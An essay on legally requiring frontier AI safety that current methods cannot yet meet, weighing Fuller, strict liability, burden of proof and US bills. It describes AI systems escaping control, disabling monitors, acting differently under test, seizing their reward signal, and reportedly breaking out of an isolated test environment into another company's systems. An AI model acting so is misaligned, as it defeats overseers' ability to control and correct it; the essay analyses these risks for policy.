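# Legally requiring AI safety that current methods cannot yet deliver

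## The question and the terms it turns on

Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) set out what companies that build advanced AI systems owe the public. In the United States, the states acted first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. Later that year, several members of Congress and the head of one of the largest AI companies proposed going further by letting the government stop a company from training or releasing a model that falls short of a required level of safety. Current methods of making AI systems safe and checking their safety cannot reliably deliver the level that some of these proposals call for. May a legislature require that level anyway, and should it?

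### A demand that no developer can fully meet

A law might require a developer to show, before it releases a model, that the model will not escape human control. Bills in Congress already use similar language. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model "evading control of such developer" among the possible causes. "Escape" here refers to behaviour and implies nothing about what a model wants. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers, disable the software that monitors it, or keep running after its operators try to stop it.

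Such a rule is hard to draft because specialists have not agreed on what loss of control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the definitions in use and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines it much more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A model that ignored a stop command for an hour, until an engineer cut the power, would arguably meet the European definition but would fall far short of the report's. A developer's chance of satisfying the rule therefore depends partly on which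 definition the drafter picks.

The rule would apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose usage shaped much of the later debate, adds the condition that the model could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute.

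No developer can make the required showing, partly because of the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns may differ from what they meant. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Until then, an observer could not have told whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to go to that spot. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the same report that the general problem of alignment remains open.

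Another route is interpretability, which means using a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. Mature methods would let a developer check directly which of the two goals the coin agent had learned, but researchers cannot yet read a large model well enough to rule out a hidden tendency to evade control.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous capability before release. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

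A developer would normally set out its showing in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and traces them to older safety-critical industries. A safety case is therefore an argument that the risk is acceptable in a stated use, whereas the rule above, read literally, allows no risk and specifies no use.

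### Three meanings of "cannot"

When a developer says it cannot comply, it may mean that the necessary technology does not exist yet, that compliance would cost too much, or that nothing could ever count as compliance. A legislature has reason to respond differently to each.

Some goals are *not yet possible*. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe a regulatory goal as unachievable at present when it requires technology that does not exist. Measures of loss of control are an example. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objected that a proposed framework relied on such measures, on evaluation methods and on a body of certified assessors, none of which existed. The institute worried that Congress might displace state laws quickly and then wait years for the tools meant to replace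 them, though it did not suggest that the tools would never exist.

Other goals are *possible only at a prohibitive cost*. With existing technology, a developer could go a long way towards keeping a model under control by running it on a sealed machine with no network connection, giving it no permission to execute code or send messages, and having a person read every output before anyone acts on it. But these restrictions would remove most of what customers pay for, which is a system that works by itself on their files, accounts and networks. Where a cost becomes prohibitive is a matter of judgement, and developers already bear some of this cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (the walling-off of a program from other systems) across its research in August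 2026. The judgement also depends on who bears the cost. A safeguard that wipes out a company's profit on a model may still be worthwhile for society if the harm it prevents is large enough.

Researchers who plan for emergencies make a similar distinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, since responders can still do something useful in the first case.

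Finally, some goals are *impossible in principle*. Guha and colleagues point out that fairness has several technical interpretations, often in tension, so a statute could require two that conflict. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to flag loan applicants who will default. The statute requires the system to catch the same share of future defaulters in two groups and to wrongly flag the same share of reliable borrowers. It also requires the same share of flags to be correct in both groups. If 400 of every 1,000 applicants default in group A and 200 of every 1,000 in group B, a system that catches 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will meet the first two requirements but fail the third. In group A it flags 320 defaulters and 60 reliable borrowers, so 84% of its flags are correct. In group B it flags 160 defaulters and 80 reliable borrowers, so only 67% are correct. As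 long as the groups default at different rates, only a system that never wrongly flags a reliable borrower could meet all three requirements. For any other system, further research will not reconcile them.

The rule on escape can fall under any of these meanings, depending on its wording. Taken literally, "will not escape" requires certainty. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that developers can make the risks very small, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". If the rule limits the risk to, for example, less than one chance in a million each year, a developer might one day meet it, but nobody has a method for measuring whether a model does. If the rule permits release only on sealed machines, a developer can come close to meeting it today but would lose most of its market.

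We can't always tell in advance which meaning applies. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing research directions will be enough as systems grow more capable. Two people may agree about every present limitation and still want very different laws if one expects a few more years of work to solve alignment and the other doubts that people could ever reliably control a system far more capable than themselves.

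### Three forms of mandate

Whether a developer can comply also depends on what kind of rule the legislature writes.

An *outcome standard* specifies the required result and lets the developer choose the method. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 contains one. It would ban models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people, according to Scripps News in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

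A *conduct standard* fixes what the developer must do, whatever the result. In an earlier essay, Amodei described transparency laws that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois, which were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) goes further. Developers would also have to show how they had mitigated a defined set of catastrophic risks, and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results. An agency that may reject what developers show is judging the result, so the requirement is no longer purely a conduct standard.

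A *conditional prohibition* bans an activity until someone shows that a stated safety condition holds. The Sanders–Casar bill has this form. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment. Amodei has proposed a milder version, which InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes as a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

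The table applies each form to the rule on escape, using one chance in a million each year as an invented safety level.

| Form | How the rule might read | Can a developer comply today? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome standard | Every frontier model in use must have less than a one-in-a-million chance each year of escaping human control. | Not while its model stays in use, except by luck. It has no means of knowing whether the model meets the level. |
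| Conduct standard | Before release, a developer must run a listed set of tests for escape and publish the results. | Yes. The model may still be far more dangerous than the level allows. |
| Conditional prohibition | No developer may release a frontier model until an agency accepts evidence that the chance is below one in a million each year. | Yes, by not releasing the model. |

The outcome standard and the conditional prohibition in the table contain the same number, but a developer with a model in service has no way to be sure it meets the outcome standard. A developer can comply fully with the prohibition by not releasing its model, which requires no new technology. Companies have shown that they can wait, at least for short periods. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI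 puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies chose to delay and expected the delay to end. An open-ended legal ban would be just as simple to obey but would cost developers far more.

A developer could also satisfy the outcome standard by withdrawing its model. In practice, the two rules differ in who must prove what, and when. Under an ordinary outcome standard, a regulator must show that a model fell short, often after something has gone wrong. Under the conditional prohibition, the developer must show that the model is good enough before putting it on the market. If neither can prove its case, which is roughly the present situation with loss of control, the outcome standard leaves the model on the market and the prohibition keeps it off.

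The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill that Scripps News describes, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful models. This resembles a duty to install and service equipment, but it becomes an outcome standard if a model has copied itself to computers the developer does not own, because a working switch in the developer's data centre would no longer be enough to shut the model down.

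### Legal power and justification

"You cannot require the impossible" may be a claim about law or about policy. The legal claim is that the legislature has no power to enact such a rule, or that a court would refuse to enforce it. In the United States, whether that is true depends partly on the Constitution, whose First Amendment may protect some of what people produce with AI models, and partly on whether Congress has clearly given an agency the authority it tries to use. The policy claim is that the rule would be unjustified because it would be unfair to those it binds, useless, or harmful on balance.

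Whether the government has the authority to impose a requirement and whether the requirement is justified are separate questions. Congress has the power to pass many unwise laws, and an agency may lack the authority to impose a sensible rule. Guha and colleagues warn that rules drawn up without regard to feasibility may be only for show or may backfire. That is an argument about justification, and it would hold even if every court upheld the rules. A bill's chance of passing, which is slim for the Sanders–Casar bill, does not settle either question.

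People take three main positions on whether such a requirement is justified. Some, with concerns close to those of Guha and colleagues, hold that the law should not require what no one can do. Others would bind developers now and leave them to wait until they can comply. This group includes supporters of a ban on what Casar calls "AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Still others would impose duties qualified by words such as "reasonable" or "state of the art", and tighten them as methods improve.

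## The case against requiring what no developer can yet do

The idea that nobody has a duty to do the impossible dates back at least to Roman law. The jurist Celsus stated it as a rule, and the compilers of Justinian's *Digest*, the sixth-century collection of Roman law, placed his line among their general maxims. Roman lawyers applied the idea to promises. Gaius, another jurist, gave the example of a man who promises to hand over a centaur and owes nothing, because centaurs do not exist.

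Philosophers call a similar principle "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant. Under this principle, a person has no duty to do what they cannot do. So if no developer can show that a frontier model will stay under human control, no developer has a duty to show it, and a statute that punishes this failure punishes developers who have done no wrong.

The principle is weaker when people cause their own inability. A man who sells the same car to two buyers cannot deliver it to both, but he has still wronged the buyer who goes without. A developer that chooses to build a model it cannot control may be in a similar position. Opponents of impossible standards therefore need another argument, and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller supplied one about what such rules do to a legal system.

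### Fuller's principle

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller described eight ways a lawmaker can fail to make law. For example, rules may be secret, retroactive, unclear or contradictory, or they may require the impossible. In each case, even willing people cannot reliably follow the rules.

Fuller compared the legislator with a teacher. A good teacher often asks pupils for more than they can manage, to stretch them, and can still praise what they achieve when they fall short. But when people cannot do what a statute requires, the official who enforces it must weaken respect for law, either by unjustly punishing them for something they could not help or by overlooking the breach, which teaches everyone that they can ignore the statute.

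The comparison matters for AI because a legislature may deliberately set a standard that developers cannot yet meet, to make them try harder. Suppose Congress enacted the one-in-a-million limit on escape as an outcome standard, and none of the six companies with models on the market could show that its model met it. The agency in charge could penalise all six or leave them all alone. If it left them alone, the companies might also take rules they could follow, such as a duty to report accidents, less seriously.

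Fuller's deeper reason was that ordering a person to do the impossible conveys "indifference to his powers of self-determination", as he wrote in a passage reproduced in Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*. That reason carries less weight here because frontier AI statutes normally bind companies, though it would matter more if a statute threatened engineers or executives with prison.

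Fuller also distinguished duties, the basic rules an ordered society needs, from aspirations towards excellence. He warned that if duty extends too far, "the iron hand of imposed obligation may stifle experiment". An opponent of strict AI standards could argue that provable control of a frontier model is an aspiration, and so a reasonable goal for researchers but a poor legal minimum. However, Fuller counted the rule against killing among the most basic duties, and there is a good case for including a rule meant to prevent mass deaths. Although avoiding those deaths is a duty, proving that a model is under control may still be an aspiration.

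### Strict liability

Under strict liability, many legal systems already hold people liable for harm they took every reasonable care to avoid. A contractor that uses explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution. Fuller accepted a limited form of this, because a business that takes on an activity with foreseeable risks can calculate in advance what accidents will cost and treat that as an expense. The law then requires the contractor to pay for the damage its blasting causes, but doesn't require it never to break a window. Fuller objected far more strongly to strict criminal liability, which makes criminals of people who acted carefully and meant no harm.

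Whether Fuller's exception covers AI depends on whether a developer can do the calculation. Blasting contractors and their insurers have long records of accidents to work from. There is no comparable record of frontier models escaping control and causing a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate with any confidence how often it would happen. On his reasoning, strict liability looks acceptable for common and modest AI accidents but is harder to defend for rare catastrophes.

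Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, argues that Fuller misdescribed the problem with strict liability. It very rarely requires the impossible, because the person could usually have done something else, such as buying less dynamite. The problem is that the person had no way at the time to be sure of avoiding liability. Gardner considers this a defect, since people should be able to predict and avoid the legal consequences of their actions, but he holds that a defective rule is still law. He also thinks the defect matters more in criminal law than in private law, where sparing the defendant leaves the injured person to bear the loss.

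Gardner's correction applies closely to an outcome standard for AI. A developer can fairly complain that it cannot ensure compliance while keeping its model in use. That complaint is weaker than saying compliance is impossible, and weaker still if the penalty is compensation for victims.

### An undeclared ban

Opponents also make arguments specific to AI that do not depend on Fuller. One is that a standard no one can meet amounts to a ban that the legislature has not declared. If a statute allows release only after a developer proves that its model is safe enough, and no method of proof exists, no developer may release a frontier model. Legislators may have voted for the statute thinking they were voting for safety checks.

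A legislature that openly debates a ban has to consider what the public would lose, such as medical research that the models might have sped up. It also has to decide whether to exempt hospitals or the armed forces, what happens to models already in use, and when the ban should end. Legislators who think they are only setting a test may never discuss any of this. The end date would then depend on a scientific discovery that nobody can schedule, and companies might spend years preparing applications that the agency had no means of approving.

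This objection is about candour, so a legislature can answer it by openly calling the requirement a ban, as Sanders and Casar did when they presented their bill as a ban on superintelligence. Their opponents can still argue that the ban is a mistake, but they cannot fairly call it hidden. The objection is strongest against a statute whose supporters promise that development will continue but set a test that no one can pass. It would be weaker if researchers produced the missing methods in two years, because the undeclared ban would then have been a delay.

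### What the rule would tell developers to do

A legislature also has to decide what to require. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei urged other companies and scientists to work on interpretability. He hoped it would become something like an MRI scan for AI that could reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. But he opposed requiring companies to run such scans "at least at this stage", because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

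Amodei's history of the field helps to explain why. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image models found single neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that responded to recognisable things such as cars or wheels. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They later learned to pick out combinations of neurons that stood for clearer concepts. They called these combinations features and found more than 30 million in a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The researchers then moved on to circuits, groups of features that show the steps a model takes from a question to an answer.

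A law written in 2020 might have required developers to report what individual neurons did, but within about a year those reports would have been of little use for language models. A later law might have required a catalogue of features, which would have covered at most about 3% of a model's concepts by Amodei's estimate.

In the same essay, Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing of how very powerful AI systems work. He thought such systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he bet that reliable scans would take five to ten years, so the systems could come first. He hoped to narrow the gap through faster research and through export controls on chips to China, which might give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. His argument was a good reason not to mandate scans in 2025,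 but it did not settle whether developers should be free to release very powerful models before the scans exist.

By 2026 Amodei wanted more than disclosure and proposed letting government block training or deployment. This is consistent with his earlier view, since a person can oppose a law that prescribes one technique and still want an agency to judge results. But it raises his 2025 question in another form, because the agency would have to decide whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its capabilities, and without reliable scans it would have to rely on weaker evidence. Amodei's 2025 essay therefore supports the case against mandating a method, but he no longer clearly opposes conditional prohibitions.

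Guha and colleagues apply a similar test to AI regulation in general. They call a rule technically feasible if "consensus technical and engineering solutions" exist for carrying it out, so a method that one laboratory finds promising would not be enough. Their example is watermarking, which places a hidden signal in AI output so that others can identify its source. Many proposals would require it, but experts dispute whether it works reliably, particularly for text. Infeasible rules can also harm bystanders. Guha and colleagues note that tools for detecting AI-written text have proved inaccurate and biased against non-native English speakers, so a school that had to use them could accuse honest students of cheating.

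Guha and colleagues also ask whether compliance would reduce the harm at a feasible cost. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training pointers on how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more good than limits on language models. We can infer little from this comparison about today's far more capable models. Still, a developer might comply fully with a rule without making the public any safer, so a legislature should check separately whether compliance would reduce the harm.

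Rules can also become outdated quickly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The same year, OpenAI released o1. Much of its improvement came from reinforcement learning and from using more computing time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

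This is good evidence that technical thresholds quickly become outdated, but the threshold in SB 1047 determined which models the bill covered, not how safe they had to be. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed covering companies instead of models, for example every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. They did not conclude that legislatures should wait.

### The discretion of officials

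A legislature could impose a general duty, such as keeping models "under effective control", instead of naming a method. Officials would then have to decide what the duty meant, and Guha and colleagues point out that experts in the field have not agreed on standards.

Fuller saw a similar danger in laws on gambling. A legislator who cannot find words to separate harmful gambling from a friendly game may ban both and trust prosecutors to pursue only the harmful kind. If no developer can meet an AI standard, the agency has even more freedom. It can pursue any company with a model on the market, perhaps one that has criticised the government, and the company could not defend itself by proving that it had complied. Courts can limit this kind of abuse, and over many years they have given vague duties such as "reasonable care" a fairly settled meaning, but they have had few chances to do the same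 for control of frontier models.

### Disclosure, reporting and resilience instead

Most of these writers want the law to start by gathering more information. In 2025 Amodei wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now.

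Incident reporting serves the same purpose. A developer can report a failure without knowing how to prevent the next one, and the reports would gradually build the record that insurers and regulators lack. California's SB 53 requires both published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. This programme would naturally include public funding for research too, because developers cannot comply without methods that do not yet exist.

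Disclosure rules can also be infeasible, however. Guha and colleagues warn that such rules may require information that nobody can collect. A duty to publish the probability that a model will escape is no more feasible than a limit on that probability. But a developer can always disclose which tests it ran and what it found.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and doubt that control is such a hard problem. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with mainly familiar harms such as inequality.

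Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they arise. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. A circuit breaker limits the damage when something goes wrong, so it can work without anyone having to prove that trading software is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this general approach, which they call resilience, for catastrophic risks from AI.

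They argue in part that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious. But slow adoption by customers does little to prevent harm from a model used inside the company that built it. OpenAI was already using its model for long tasks internally when it paused access to the model.

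A circuit breaker also works because an exchange can stop trading and reopen later. Resilience offers much less if regaining control of an AI system is extremely hard or impossible. The case for relying on resilience therefore depends heavily on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can keep control with ordinary measures.

### Which rules the objections reach

Fuller's argument about enforcement applies mainly to outcome standards. Under a conditional prohibition, a developer can comply by not releasing its model, so officials never have to choose between ignoring a breach and punishing a developer for failing to do what it could not do. An outcome standard is hardest to justify for a developer that has already published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because other people may hold copies that the developer cannot withdraw.

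The objection that these requirements are undeclared bans applies mainly to conditional prohibitions. An outcome standard amounts to a ban only if the penalties are heavy enough to make developers withdraw their models.

Uncertainty about what to require causes trouble under both kinds of rule, but sooner under a conditional prohibition. At the first application, the agency must either refuse everyone or accept evidence it knows is weak. Officials have wide discretion under both kinds of rule, but more under the prohibition, because a company can earn nothing from a new model until they approve it.

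The worry about writing immature methods into law doesn't apply to either rule in its pure form, because both let the developer choose the method. It does apply to conduct standards that list particular tests, even though developers find those easiest to obey. It would also apply to a conditional prohibition if the agency published a fixed list of the evidence it would accept.

A legislature can therefore avoid Fuller's objection by writing a conditional prohibition, but it would then have to defend the rule as a ban, which might last a long time.

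## The case for binding safety standards before anyone can meet them

People who want binding standards now generally accept that the result would be a ban of uncertain length. They begin their defence with what such a law would ask of a developer. It would not order anyone to build a safe frontier model. It would order developers not to build or release one that nobody has shown to be safe enough. The argument has four steps:

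1. The law forbids a developer to build or release a frontier model unless someone has shown that the model is safe enough.
2. A developer that does not build or release such a model obeys the law.
3. Every developer is able not to build or release one.
4. So every developer is able to obey the law, and the law does not require the impossible.

If this is right, the law is consistent with "ought implies can". Developers have also treated stopping as possible. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to halt development if they could not operate their technology safely, and a similar 2023 promise by Anthropic. It complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. That seems too harsh on OpenAI, which had held back its largest training run the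 month before, but the argument requires only that the companies can stop.

The argument shows only that developers can obey the law. A law can be possible to obey and still be bad, so supporters need a further reason to make developers wait. They also assume that developers have not already done what the law forbids and can recognise a forbidden act before they commit it, but neither assumption is always true.

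### When it is too late to refrain, or ruinous

Suppose the law takes effect while a hospital is using a frontier model to sort urgent scans. The developer can still comply by shutting the model down. A delayed release would have left the hospital where it was, but a shutdown takes away something it has come to rely on, perhaps after the staff who used to sort the scans have left. If the shutdown is sudden, patients could die. The legislature could allow some months to wind down the service, or exempt models already in use. An exemption would leave the public exposed to models that nobody has shown to be safe, and a year without accidents would be weak evidence that a model won't cause a rare catastrophe.

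The argument can fail completely once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies and so could not obey a legal order to take the model out of use. The legislature can avoid this problem by attaching the duty to publishing, which any developer can refrain from. A company that published after the law took effect would have caused its own inability to comply, like someone who sells the same car to two buyers. A company that published lawfully before then has a much better excuse, and the U.S. Constitution forbids Congress to punish it retroactively.

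The law could still order that company to stop distributing the weights, and forbid everyone else from running them. Each person with a copy could obey, so the rule might be fair to those it bound. But it might still do little to protect the public, because finding the people who disobeyed would be very hard.

A company that only builds frontier models could still obey, but only by closing or finding another business. Legislatures have closed whole trades before. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state ban on making alcohol against a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value, and it did not require the state to compensate him. A small drug company with one product takes a similar gamble when it applies for approval, but its investors knew the rules when they put in their money. Many AI investors did not, which is a reason to give them notice and time to adjust,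 but not a permanent exemption. A permanent exemption would give a company a stronger claim to continue a dangerous activity the more it depended on that activity.

### Who should have to prove what

The usual argument for making developers wait is about the burden of proof, which decides who loses when neither side can prove its case. Suppose, hypothetically, that keeping a model off the market for a year would cost society $100 billion in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. On these costs alone, release is worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe that year is below 1%, because 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion. The burden of proof would hardly matter if experts all put the chance at one in a million, or all put it at 20%. But if their estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, whichever side has to prove its case will probably lose.

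There are good reasons to place the burden on the developer. It knows the model best and controls access to it, so it can usually gather evidence more easily than a regulator can. It also collects the profits, while most of the people exposed to a catastrophe have no say in the decision. A mistaken delay is also a less serious error than a release that causes mass deaths, because a legislature can end the delay.

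However, delay also hurts outsiders, such as a patient whose treatment arrives a year late. Officials who expect blame for disasters but not for missed cures may also ask for too much proof. The argument therefore supports making developers produce the evidence, but it does not settle how much they should have to produce.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that the burden of proof should fall on developers. His essay *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?* (2024) proposes starting with "red lines", or plainly unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross these lines. A legislature could then act without first agreeing on an overall definition of safety.

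The main objection is that nobody can prove what a large model will never do, because users can put it in endlessly varied situations. Russell replies that this results from how developers have chosen to build AI. As his title suggests, he would rather they design systems they can show are safe than build powerful systems and try to make them safe afterwards. He also compares AI with nuclear power, where operators must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely but don't have to show that it is impossible.

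Russell's reply is convincing about who should bear the burden of proof, but less so about whether anyone could meet it soon, because nuclear engineers understand how a reactor works far better than AI researchers understand a large model.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains this difference using cars. American regulators require crash tests at specified speeds, mainly 35 miles per hour. Regulators know from physics that a slower crash involves less force, so a car that withstands the test should also withstand collisions at lower speeds that nobody has tested. They have no comparable theory for deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models.

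Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests from children. Every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", and no safe request does. The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and later tell a child how to build a bomb because the child asked without using it.

The example supports the view that developers can't yet show their models to be safe, but it is also a problem for any law that lifts a ban when a model passes tests, because an agency that approved the toy would have relied on a coincidence. Stanovsky and colleagues suggest requiring a person to approve what AI does in high-risk uses and warning users about possible failures in low-risk ones. They do not conclude that governments should ban such models. Human approval could work well when a model recommends a treatment and a doctor decides,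 but it offers much less protection if a model can do serious damage before anyone reviews its actions.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell addressed that danger in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*. They wrote about long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose actions by how well each is expected to serve a goal over a long period. Developers often train agents with rewards, which are numerical scores for good results. A sufficiently capable agent might get a higher score by taking control of whatever produces the score and stopping people from interfering.

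If testers give such an agent access to real networks, a dangerous one could cause harm during the test. If they confine it, it might recognise the confinement and behave well until they let it out, so a good result would prove little. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

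This moves the ban from releasing a model to building it. A developer could not comply just by keeping a dangerous agent in its own laboratory. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident of roughly this kind, in which OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

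Regulators would struggle to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable", because testing them is either dangerous or uninformative. Cohen and colleagues would have regulators estimate capability from what goes into an agent, such as the computing power used to train it. A regulator can apply a limit on these inputs before the agent exists, but o1-mini did better than many larger models, which suggests that the estimates could be badly wrong. A cautious regulator would therefore have to set the limit low, which would stop many harmless projects.

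There may also be a partial way out of the dilemma. A developer could build slightly more capable agents one at a time, keep each confined, and look for early signs of deception. This would be informative if the signs appeared before agents became good at hiding them. Nobody knows whether they would, and Cohen and colleagues make a strong case against experimenting on the most capable systems to find out.

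### Unlawful until justified

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would apply a similar burden to much more ordinary technology. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they propose making it unlawful to use a high-risk system until its developer has justified it to a licensing agency. The developer would have to show that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

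Under most existing laws, an employer can start using software that screens job applicants, and a rejected applicant can sue later, if they ever learn that software played a part. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that remedies after the event have left many injured people with little or no recourse. Under their proposal, the developer would have to justify the software before employers could use it.

The main difficulty is that some of these requirements can conflict, as the definitions of fairness did for the bank and its loan applicants. The bank could address this by justifying its choice of one definition for lending decisions, and the agency could accept or reject its reasons. But this works only if the statute leaves the choice open, because no bank could ever get a licence if it had to meet conflicting definitions.

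Many of these systems also make large numbers of similar decisions with results that people can check. A bank, for example, can compare its predictions with which borrowers later repaid their loans. Many developers could therefore qualify with existing methods, so a rule that made their systems unlawful by default need not keep them off the market for long. The same rule would be much harsher on frontier models, because no comparable record exists for catastrophic loss of control.

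### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Russell and Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI scientist.

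A developer could not lift this prohibition just by submitting evidence about its own model. It would have to persuade scientists in general, and the public would also have to agree. The public might object for reasons other than safety, such as not wanting machines that could replace people in most kinds of work. Under the statement's terms, the prohibition would then remain even if every scientist were satisfied.

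Critics can fairly ask who would decide that a consensus existed, and how scientists could reach one about a machine that nobody had built. Supporters can answer that a one-sentence statement can leave the procedure to legislators, and that engineers judge the designs of bridges and reactors before construction. Judging an AI design before it is built, however, would require a theory of AI that researchers have not yet developed.

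Russell has said that the statement asks only for adequate safety measures, not for a ban in the usual sense. That description is reasonable if researchers find such measures within a few years, but if they never do, the prohibition will be permanent.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their forthcoming bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. Some outlets, including MeriTalk, reported the announcement as the bill's introduction, but the sponsors did not unveil the legislation until 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that day that the bill did not yet have a number.

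The definition of superintelligence narrowed between the earlier summary and the later press release. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A system that equalled people at many tasks but did not outperform them in most domains might have met the September 3 definition, but would not meet the later one. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its performance elsewhere.

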